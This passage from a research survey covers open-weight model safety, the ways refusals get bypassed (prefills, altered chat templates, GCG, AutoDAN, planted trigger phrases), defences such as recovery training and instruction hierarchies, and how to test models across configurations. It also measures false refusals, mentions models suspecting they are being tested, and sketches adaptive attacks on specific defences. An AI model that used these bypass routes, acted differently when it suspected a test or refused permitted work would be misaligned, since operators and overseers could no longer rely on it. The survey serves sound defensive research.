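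Casper and colleagues find that filtering works for knowledge of whole scientific fields but not for simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic text. Hate speech needs no specialist knowledge, so there is little to filter out, and the developer of an open model must rely mainly on refusals.

### Licences and separate classifiers

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but most open models lack such a licence. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85.0% stated a licence, but only 21.2% came with a policy on acceptable use. Permissive software licences such as Apache 2.0, which grant broad rights with almost no conditions, covered 61.4% of the models. A separate use policy conflicts with such a licence and may have no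 legal force. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights.

Restrictions also get lost as people build new models from old ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited more than 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories and found that evidence that a restriction applied halved about every 1.3 generations of derived models. After seven generations, at least 80% of the models had too little public information to tell which restrictions applied. To enforce even a valid licence, the developer must find the person who broke it, and someone running a model at home leaves no record with the developer.

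Several companies publish classifiers alongside their models, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard), IBM (Granite Guardian) and NVIDIA (NemoGuard). A person who wants harmful answers won't install one. Tse and colleagues still see value in them because they prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated users and give companies a starting point for their own safety systems. They help most on hosting services and in products, where the user doesn't control the software.

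### The case for and against open release

The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that people should judge open release by its *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies. Tse and colleagues, following a 2024 paper by Kapoor and others, argue that an open model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss, noting that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

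The main objection to judging a release by the risk it adds is that the baseline moves with every release. If ten successive models each scored 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each would add little, but together they would add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues go further and recommend a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, since a host's monitoring and filters would reduce some of the risk. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and called the methods for reducing their risks immature. On that estimate, restrictions on a hosted model delay wide access to its abilities by months, and the delay is useful mainly if defenders use the time.

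Some of the same researchers also argue for openness. Casper and colleagues value open weights for research and for spreading power beyond a few companies, and cite the independent safety research that DeepSeek-R1's release made possible. Much of the evidence on why refusals fail, including Leong and colleagues' experiments on the template region, required access to model weights. Tse and colleagues add that open models let people keep sensitive data on their own premises, work without an internet connection and adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. Outsiders can also check a developer's safety claims, although Casper and colleagues note that some major open-weight developers still create legal obstacles to good-faith testing.

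Not all of these benefits require the same degree of openness. Researchers and auditors could do much of their work if the developer gave access only to approved people, but the developer would then choose its own critics. To work independently of the developer, they need the weights themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and the risk of misuse. Z.AI, whose staff helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, took a similar approach with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then gave wider access through an API, and published the weights last. Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to find problems, but publishing the weights can't be reversed. A developer would therefore learn more from a worst-case test before publishing them than from months of watching API customers, who use the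 model with its safeguards in place.

### What European rules ask

The European Union's AI Act bases its duties for open models largely on how much computation was used to train them. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models mainly cover those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk". Models above that threshold are not exempt if they have an open licence. Tse and colleagues list the duties for these models as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and maintaining cybersecurity. For an open model, cybersecurity presumably matters most before release, because the weights are public afterwards.

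The EU AI Act excuses developers who release models under free and open-source licences from much of the technical documentation it requires of others, unless the models are classed as posing systemic risk. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Retraining an open model for a new field might meet that test, but the easiest ways around a refusal, deleting the system prompt or prefilling a reply, almost certainly don't. Tse and colleagues consider it an open question who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

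## Training safety to hold across templates, system prompts and prefills

Developers can rarely choose every configuration in which their models will run, but they can try to train refusals that survive a change of template, system prompt or response opening. Most published methods do well against the attacks they were designed to stop. Fewer have been tested on configurations left out of training or against attackers who know about the defence, though such tests are more informative.

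### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues, who diagnosed shallow safety alignment in 2024, also tried the most direct remedy on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A *recovery example* consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model reads the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and training makes the refusal more likely as the continuation. The objective also includes harmless requests $x'$ with ordinary answers $y'$:

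$$\min_\theta \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The harmful tokens appear only as context, so training does not reward the model for writing them. Their number, $k$, is 0 in half of the cases, which gives an ordinary refusal, and is drawn uniformly from 1 to 100 in the other half. The safety data, only 256 examples, has a weight $\alpha$ of 0.2, so about a tenth of the total weight goes to teaching the model to recover from a harmful start. The harmless answers came from the original model, to keep its ordinary behaviour from drifting.

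The table gives attack success rates before and after this training. HEx-PHI is the set of 330 harmful requests that the team used throughout.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG (optimised strings), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
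| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training seemed to make the model only slightly less helpful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. AlpacaEval is a weak test for false refusals, because ordinary instructions seldom resemble harmful ones.

The prefills in the table all fall within the 100 tokens that the training covered. *Any-Depth Alignment* used 500-token prefills to test a Gemma-2-9B model trained by the same method. The model refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the original Gemma refused at most 1.3%. The effect of the training therefore carried over only partly to longer prefills. These refusal rates may be slightly too low, since the test looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would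 miss a model that changed course in other words.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the protection. After 50 steps, the same Gemma model's refusal rate under 100-token prefills dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama-2 lose less safety under harmless fine-tuning, so the benefit may depend on the model or the attack.

GCG, an attack that recovery training didn't include, still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests. An attacker who knew about the training could do better by optimising for a longer harmful passage, instead of only for an agreeable opening as GCG normally does. AutoDAN, which writes fluent jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 94% of requests to the recovery-trained Gemma, compared with 92% to the original.

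*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method designed to defend against jailbreak prompts, and prefills are outside its main threat model. Against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens, the method lowered the average attack success rate on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. The rate on Llama-3-8B stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, and the paper acknowledges that some models may also need training on prefills.

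### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Recovery examples extend safety further into the reply. Qi and colleagues also tried to protect the safety already present in the first few tokens when someone fine-tunes the model. Their objective replaces the ordinary loss on each token $y_t$ with

$$-\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

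where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. If $R$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, training on that token has the usual strength multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+R^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start of fine-tuning, $R$ is 1 and the weight is 1. $\beta_t$ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.1 for every token after that. If fine-tuning has made one of the second to fifth tokens ten times as likely as it was, the weight is 2/101, or about 0.02, and training on that token nearly stops. For a later token with the same increase, the weight is still 0.89.

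The constraint limited the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and it also helped against two other attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training the model to see itself as absolutely obedient raised its attack success rate to 79.5% without the constraint and 8.1% with it. Planting a hidden trigger phrase raised the rate on prompts containing the phrase to 90.9% without the constraint and 10.9% with it.

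Harmless fine-tuning is the fairest test of how much the constraint reduces task performance. When Llama-2 was trained on a dialogue-summary task, the constraint lowered its attack success rate from 23.4% with the ordinary loss to 3.2%, and its task score from 51.7 to 50.1. On school mathematics, ordinary training did little damage to safety (the attack success rate was 3.3%), and the constraint reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Gemma lost at most 0.6 points on any of the three harmless tasks.

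All three attacks come from an earlier paper, and none was designed to get around the constraint. Someone who knew about the constraint could write training answers that open with a refusal and turn harmful after the fifth token, where the constraint is weak. The method also works only when a company controls the training, for example by selling fine-tuning through an API. A person with the weights would use the ordinary loss instead.

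### Training on altered templates

Jiang and colleagues applied the same idea to the chat template. They built training examples from their own attacks, which remove or replace the template or supply the first words of the reply. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on 60% of these examples and tested it on the other 40%. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer, according to Llama Guard 2, and the model's MT-Bench score. The third column shows the results of a safety reminder in the system prompt without any training.

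| Condition | No defence | Safety reminder | 5 training passes | 20 training passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own template | 3.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No template | 40.4% | 16.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| ChatML | 37.9% | 2.7% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed opening | 89.4% | 63.3% | 23.1% | 1.9% |
| Opening written for the request | 88.5% | 86.2% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 | 6.02 |

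Five passes of training nearly eliminated harmful answers without a template but hardly changed the rate under ChatML. Learning to refuse in one altered format evidently didn't teach Vicuna to refuse in another, so it may also fail to refuse in formats that the training left out. Jiang and colleagues didn't test any such format, since the held-out examples came from the same attacks as the training data. They also didn't search for new templates to attack the trained model, as Shen and colleagues later did with ordinary models.

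They call the fall from 6.28 to 6.02 a significant loss of performance. Mistral 7B lost the same 0.26 points when its developer's optional safety prompt was on, so the loss seems tolerable for a product that faces altered templates. They tried the method only on Vicuna, the easiest of their models to break, and didn't measure false refusals.

### Training on which instructions take priority

A system prompt protects a product only if the model keeps following it when a user objects. OpenAI introduced the *instruction hierarchy* in 2024 to train this. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a formal version of the rule. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of replies still acceptable after the higher-ranked instructions, and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the replies that satisfy the next instruction down. Then

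$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it, the model can follow both instructions by describing a picture element without using the word. If the user asks the model to print the word, it can't follow both, and it should ignore the user's request.

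The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with reinforcement learning. Each task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in valid JSON, and a short program that checks whether the reply obeyed it. A second model, which has no safety training, writes a message that conflicts with the instruction. It tries several versions against the current GPT-5-Mini and submits one, so the attacks get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves. The team left out jailbreaks because a program can't judge them reliably.

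The training carried over to them anyway. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7% on OpenAI's set of difficult conversations. Average robustness across 16 tests of conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and most of the tests outside the training tasks improved. Two did not improve: a password test, where the original model already scored 99%, and a test of conflicts between system and developer messages, where the score stayed at 86%.

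Guo and colleagues also tested attackers who could adapt. They paid 127 people to break the models on tasks from the training set, usually offering a $510 bounty for each combination of model and task type. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model (52, up from 33). Adding a second model to check the replies lowered their success rate to 7.1%. The team then trained an attacking model against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate started low but climbed throughout training. The defence therefore makes attacks harder but does not stop a well-equipped attacker.

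A model can score well on this kind of test by refusing whenever it sees a secret or a conflict. To prevent that, the training data included harmless requests rewritten to look forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. An ablation without these requests measured their effect.

| Training data | Robustness | Score for avoiding false refusals | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
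| Without the harmless look-alikes | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |

A developer who looked only at robustness and safety would choose the second model. But even the first model did worse on some measures. GPT-5-Mini's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on typical ChatGPT questions fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, while its science and mathematics scores held steady.

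Other methods vary the same approach. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning about which instruction ranks higher. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and the other half stayed compatible so that the model being trained had to tell the two apart. Guo and colleagues object that the method uses fixed attacks and is more prone to false refusals. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a five-level hierarchy that separates the developer's system prompt from each user's settings and messages. Another method adds a learned signal for the speaker's role to every token, so that the role doesn't depend only on the markers around a message.

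Models trained to rank the system prompt above the user's request can still fail to follow that ranking. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that models can give too much internal weight to the user's request when the two conflict. Tests can miss such failures in agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, one of the broadest tests, gives models ready-made tool results instead of letting them run the tools.

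The approach assumes that the template labels every speaker correctly. Guo and colleagues tested messages that imitate a system message, and their model resisted these better after training. But their ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages leaves out the assistant's own turn, so it includes no rule for prefills. Anyone running an open-weight model can also write the system message, and a model that ranks instructions perfectly will then obey that person more reliably.

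### Stopping partway through an answer

A host can prompt the model to reconsider a reply while writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* uses the tokens that open an assistant turn, where the model's state shows most clearly whether the reply so far is harmful. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished reply, adds those tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more. If a refusal appears, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original. A second version generates no extra text and instead applies a linear probe to the model's state at the inserted tokens.

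On Gemma-2-9B with 500-token prefills, the first version refused 79% to 94% of harmful requests and the probe refused at least 99.7%, while recovery training reached at most 61%. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe still refused over 99% of harmful requests with 100-token prefills. Each check added about 25 milliseconds regardless of reply length, while a separate classifier took nearly half a second on a 10,000-token reply.

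The probe was not trained on the test sets, so its result on long prefills is good evidence of generalisation. In the paper's tests, four standard jailbreak methods succeeded less than 3% of the time on average, but none of them was designed to fool the probe. The paper acknowledges that a few harmful tokens may reach the user before generation stops, and that anyone who runs the weights can switch the checks off.

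Without such a check, a model may reconsider too late. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* tested Qwen3-8B with prefills on 384 harmful requests. The baseline model deliberated about safety in 145 replies, but 136 of those were harmful, typically because the deliberation came after the harmful text. With the paper's own training method, the attack success rate was 44.5%, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for other methods of preserving safety. The rate was 47.4% before the model's safety was damaged, so the method restored its earlier resistance to prefills without improving it much.

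### Restoring refusal inside the model

*J-Anchor* changes the model's internal state during the reply instead of interrupting the reply. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly a state in the middle of the model pushes the final output towards particular words. The method derives directions in the model's state for refusal, from a list of words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and for harmfulness, from a list of words such as "illegal". It then scores any token by how far its state lies along these directions, in standard deviations from the average for harmless conversations.

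These scores show how a prefill works. Both signals weaken as the supplied text gets longer, but refusal fades faster. By the end it can be as low as in a harmless conversation, while harmfulness remains detectable. J-Anchor therefore records both scores at the assistant's role marker, before the prefill can affect them, and sets a target for refusal:

$$z^{*} = \rho \, \max(z_{\text{refusal}}, z_{\text{harm}})$$

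with $\rho$ set to 2 or 3 depending on the model. Suppose the refusal score at the marker is 2, the harm score is 1.5 and $\rho$ is 3. The target is then 6. If the refusal score falls to 1 during the prefill, the software adds 5 standard deviations in the refusal direction. Once the model writes its own text, the software steps in only when the score drops below its original value of 2, and again restores it towards 6. If both scores at the marker are low, a gate leaves the whole conversation alone.

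The paper compared J-Anchor with both versions of the method from *Any-Depth Alignment*. The fixed prefill was a single agreeable opening, and the long prefill was 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Attack success rates are for StrongREJECT. The last two columns give false refusals of 250 harmless XSTest questions, scored by two judge models.

| Model | Defence | Fixed prefill | 500-token prefill | False refusals, WildGuard | False refusals, DeepSeek |
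|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| | Inserted tokens | 1.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 11.6% |
| | Probe | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| | J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | None | 82.7% | 92.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| | Inserted tokens | 0.0% | 0.3% | 37.6% | 18.8% |
| | Probe | 4.8% | 8.9% | 60.4% | 12.8% |
| | J-Anchor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
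| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 77.3% | 91.7% | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| | Inserted tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| | Probe | 0.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 4.8% |
| | J-Anchor | 0.3% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

J-Anchor blocks nearly all of these prefills with a modest increase in false refusals. Its advantage over the probe is less certain because it depends on which model judges the refusals. The probe wrongly refuses 60.4% of harmless questions on Gemma when WildGuard is the judge, but only 12.8% when DeepSeek is, which is lower than J-Anchor's 15.6%. The comparison with the inserted-token version is also somewhat unfair, because a broader list of refusal phrases was used for that version on harmless questions than on harmful ones. J-Anchor's advantage over the probe is clearer on mathematics. On one set of 100 problems, the probe lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 92% to 80%, while J-Anchor lowered it only to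 90%. J-Anchor was less effective on Qwen3-8B, where long prefills still succeeded on 11.5% of requests.

In a control experiment that pushed the model's state in random directions, 49.5% of fixed prefills still succeeded on Llama, as expected if the refusal direction matters. On Gemma, 0.3% succeeded, about the same as with J-Anchor. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish a refusal from a garbled reply, so part of J-Anchor's gain on Gemma may come from garbling replies rather than causing refusals.

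The paper also measured false refusals only in conversations without prefills, so its results don't show whether J-Anchor would interfere with ordinary uses, such as an operator starting every reply with an opening brace to get JSON. It didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence either. The obvious target would be the gate, which opens only if the model registers the request as risky at the role marker. The paper tested prefills only with undisguised requests. A jailbreak that disguises the request might keep the gate closed, and the prefill would then work as it does without the defence.

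### The price in false refusals

Recovery training adds more refusals to the data, and their wording may matter as much as their number. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the stock refusal in a typical safety answer ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") from the reason for it. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

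| Safety answers in training | Harmless XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered | MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal in the middle | 58% | 3% | 3% |
| Stock refusal at the end | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered. The model also answered slightly more of the MaliciousInstruct requests, as did Mistral, whose rate rose from 0% to 6%. The two kinds of training gave almost the same safety on four sets of jailbreak prompts.

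Kim and Kim traced the effect to repetition. Starting every safety answer with a polite thank-you, which has nothing to do with refusing, also lowered the share of harmless questions the model answered, to 44%. In another test, they added the stock refusal only to answers to requests containing one word, such as "shoot". The share answered then fell from 88% to 72% for harmless questions with that word, but mostly did not fall for those with other risky words. A fixed opening seems to teach the model to react to surface features of the request, much as a fixed template encourages it to rely on the template's tokens.

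The study included no prefills. A model trained only on reasons might be harder to derail with a prefill, since its safe behaviour doesn't depend on one opening, or easier, since it has never practised breaking off a harmful answer. This would be easy to test with recovery examples that end in a specific reason instead of a stock refusal. The evidence on whether recovery training increases false refusals is mixed. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 14.0% for the original, but that the recovery-trained Llama-2 refused more harmless requests than before.

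### Claude Haiku 4.5 and its unknown training

Brůna and colleagues' tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 show that a commercial service can accept prefills and still refuse harmful requests almost every time. The results don't identify a training method that others could copy, because Anthropic hasn't published how it trained the model and Anthropic's own safeguards were running during the tests.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, resisted short prefills well but refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Inserting the opening tokens of a new assistant turn raised its refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 tokens. Brůna and colleagues gave Haiku only an opening, with or without harmful reasoning, rather than a long stretch of harmful answer. Haiku may have learned to start refusing at any point in a harmful answer, or it may, like Sonnet 4, stop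 refusing reliably after a longer prefill than they tested.

Testing longer prefills could help separate the candidate explanations. If recovery training protects Haiku 4.5, refusals should become rarer as prefills grow well beyond the lengths used in training, and they should appear in the model's own words. A separate classifier should work at least as well on longer prefills, because more harmful text is easier to detect. Outsiders can run this test because Haiku 4.5 still accepts prefills, and they could add harmless prefills to measure how much the resistance interferes with harmless requests. Only Anthropic can run it with the classifiers off.

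## Testing a model in the configurations it will run in

A safety score applies only to the configuration and attacks tested. Claude Haiku 4.5's near-zero attack success rates, for example, hold only for the prefills that Brůna and colleagues tried, with Anthropic's safeguards running. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mostly withstood prefills when its reasoning was left intact but failed when the reasoning was skipped, so neither result alone describes the model's safety. A company with one product needs results for that product's configuration, while a developer that publishes weights needs results for many configurations.

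### A small grid

A *configuration grid* takes a few versions of each setting and tests every combination. A grid for an open-weight model might look like this.

| Setting | Versions |
|---|---|
| Chat template | The developer's own; ChatML; none |
| System prompt | None; a short safety prompt; a product's own prompt |
| Prefill | None; an opening written for the request |
| Temperature | 0; the developer's recommended value |

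This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations, or *cells*. If the tester collects five replies per cell to each of the 179 harmful requests in ClearHarm, which Struppek and colleagues used, a judge model has to score 36 × 179 × 5 = 32,220 replies.

Varying another setting multiplies the number of replies a test needs. Gupta and Tanwisuth varied only the system prompt, but running 3,370 test items under 72 prompts on ten open models took more than 2.4 million replies. They sent few requests to the three frontier models because of the cost.

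A first pass of ten requests per cell can find the worst cells with only 360 replies. If a cell's true attack success rate is 60%, the chance that all ten requests fail to get a harmful answer is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. A cell with a 2% rate would produce no harmful answers 82% of the time, so detecting small differences still requires the full test. The ten requests should cover different kinds of harm, since a cell may be unsafe for only one of them.

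Some testers can't run every cell in this grid. On Claude Opus 5.5, they could vary only the system prompt, using the grid's three options. Anyone with a model's weights can run all 36 cells.

### The average and the worst cell

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in 35 cells and 60% in the last one. Its average is

$$\frac{35 \times 2\% + 60\%}{36} \approx 3.6\%$$

Another model that gives harmful answers at a rate of 3.6% in every configuration has the same average. An operator could run it in any of the 36 configurations and get similar results. The first model is very unsafe in one configuration, which accounts for nearly half of its harmful answers and might result from an ordinary mistake such as a missing template.

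The average also weights every cell equally, as if people used each one equally often. Someone who wants harmful answers from an open model will look for the worst cell, so the developer should report that cell separately. For a product with a fixed configuration, the cell for that configuration matters most.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that averages hid large differences between models. The study tested six models directly and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that add steps around a model. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question among several model calls and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across all six models and four benchmarks, it lowered scores by 7.3 points on average, which describes neither model's result.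 The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, probably in part because opposite shifts cancelled out.

Some of the map-reduce effect comes from the question format. The splitting step often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the model answered them as open questions. Switching otherwise identical questions between the two formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, and the formats also used different scoring methods. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a configuration changes what a test measures than that it changes how safely a model behaves. The study also didn't include a set of plainly harmful requests, such as ClearHarm, and Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, helped to build the test software. But whatever the cause, a score from one configuration was a poor guide to the score in another, which supports Gringras's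 conclusion that each configuration needs its own test.

### What a clean result rules out

If a cell produces no harmful answers to 179 requests, its true rate may still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^{179} = 0.05$$

which gives about 1.7%. At that rate, a tester would still see no harmful answers in one test out of 20.

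Five replies per request make 895 replies per cell. If all were independent, a clean result would rule out rates above about 0.3%. But five replies to the same request tend to agree, so the real limit is between 0.3% and 1.7%. Neither limit applies to requests unlike those in the test set. In September 2026, OpenAI added a similar caution to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

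Chance can also make a cell look worse than it is. Suppose all 36 cells have a true rate of 2% and the tester collects one reply per request. If the cells' errors are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one cell will show eight or more harmful answers, a measured rate of at least 4.5%. The tester should therefore rerun the worst cell with new replies before reporting it; a cell at 60% will still stand out.

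### Harmless requests in every cell

A cell can look safe just because the model refuses everything or writes nonsense. Either problem can affect some cells and not others, so testers have to run harmless requests in every cell and count useful answers as well as refusals. Adding XSTest's 250 harmless questions, again with five replies each, brings the grid's total to 77,220 replies.

Anthropic publishes both kinds of result for two configurations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model on the API, without a system prompt, to the model in the claude.ai app, with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. The test requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. A reply counts as harmless if it doesn't help with the harm requested.

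| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | Same, claude.ai | False refusals, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

In the app, Opus 5 gave 60% fewer harmful replies (1.46% against 3.66%) and about five times as many false refusals. Whether this is a good trade depends on what share of requests are harmful. If 1 in 100 requests on these sensitive subjects were harmful, the app would give about 2 fewer harmful replies and 38 more false refusals per 10,000 requests.

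The app made a bigger difference in long conversations. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 69% of test conversations on the API and 90% in the app, though each figure has a margin of error of nine points. On child safety, the rates were 86% on the API and 99% in the app.

The system prompt may not explain all of these differences, because the API figures combine runs with and without reasoning, while the app always uses it. Testing the API with reasoning on and no system prompt would separate the two effects. Both sets of figures leave out the real-time probes that Anthropic runs in production, so customers may see fewer harmful replies than the table suggests. An operator with its own system prompt matches neither configuration, and Anthropic encourages such operators to add safeguards comparable to those in its app.

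### What other reports cover

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 generation reports standard safety evaluation results for Mythos 5.1, the more permissive of the two. These results describe the underlying model well, but Fable's customers presumably get more refusals.

Evaluators often disable a model's safeguards when testing it for dangerous skills. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites a test in which Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%. The 81.3% measures what Opus 5.5 can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

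OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists this result among improvements to the model itself and describes its classifiers separately, so the tests presumably ran without them. To repeat the test, an outsider would also need the requests, the system prompt and the reasoning effort setting.

Casper and colleagues found that developers of open models rarely report testing them against tampering before release, and most of the detailed evidence on prefills comes from outside researchers.

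Even when a test uses the deployed configuration, the model can pick up on other differences from real use. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Using an operator's real system prompt, tools and typical requests should make a test harder for the model to recognise. *RADE* (2026), a framework for evaluating deployed systems, recommends sampling test cases from actual use and adding adversarial and high-severity ones.

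### How benchmarks set the configuration

A benchmark that fixes the configuration makes results comparable, but it tests each model in only one configuration. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, runs four open models with their official templates, their default system prompts, no outside filters and no reasoning. These settings are clear and repeatable, but the scores may not hold for people who run the same models with reasoning on.

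Another setting that agent benchmarks usually fix without mention is when in a session the harmful request arrives. AgentHarm and Agent Safety Bench both give the agent a single task. When Sun and colleagues added ordinary tasks before that one, average safety rose by 23 points on AgentHarm and 8 points on Agent Safety Bench. The standard scores therefore measure agents at the start of a session, when they tend to be least safe.

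Software can change a setting without the tester noticing. In the experiments for *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the program that sent requests to a Qwen model put a directive to turn off reasoning in every system message. The directive was still there when the safety prompt was empty, so the paper calls this condition "no safety prompt" rather than "no system message". The paper also discloses, as few papers do, that it kept no record of the host's model revision, compression or hardware.

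*V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests 11 models as coding agents in five *harnesses*, the programs that run an agent. Some harnesses replace the tester's sampling settings or leave them to the server, so the benchmark reads the settings from the last request each run sent. This is more reliable than copying them from a configuration file.

The judge's prompt can also change a safety score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its prompt, and the measured rate of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording that kept the same structure and framing. Rewriting the judge's prompt between two runs could easily change the score more than a system prompt does.

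### What to record

| Part of the test | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and test date; for open weights, the file's hash and numerical precision |
| Template | Its full text or hash, with the token sequence for a sample conversation |
| System prompt | The full text, including anything the software adds |
| Reply opening and reasoning | Any prefill, the reasoning effort, and whether the reasoning was on |
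| Sampling | Settings in the request as sent, maximum length, and replies per request |
| Filters | Which classifiers ran, and whether a second model answered blocked requests |
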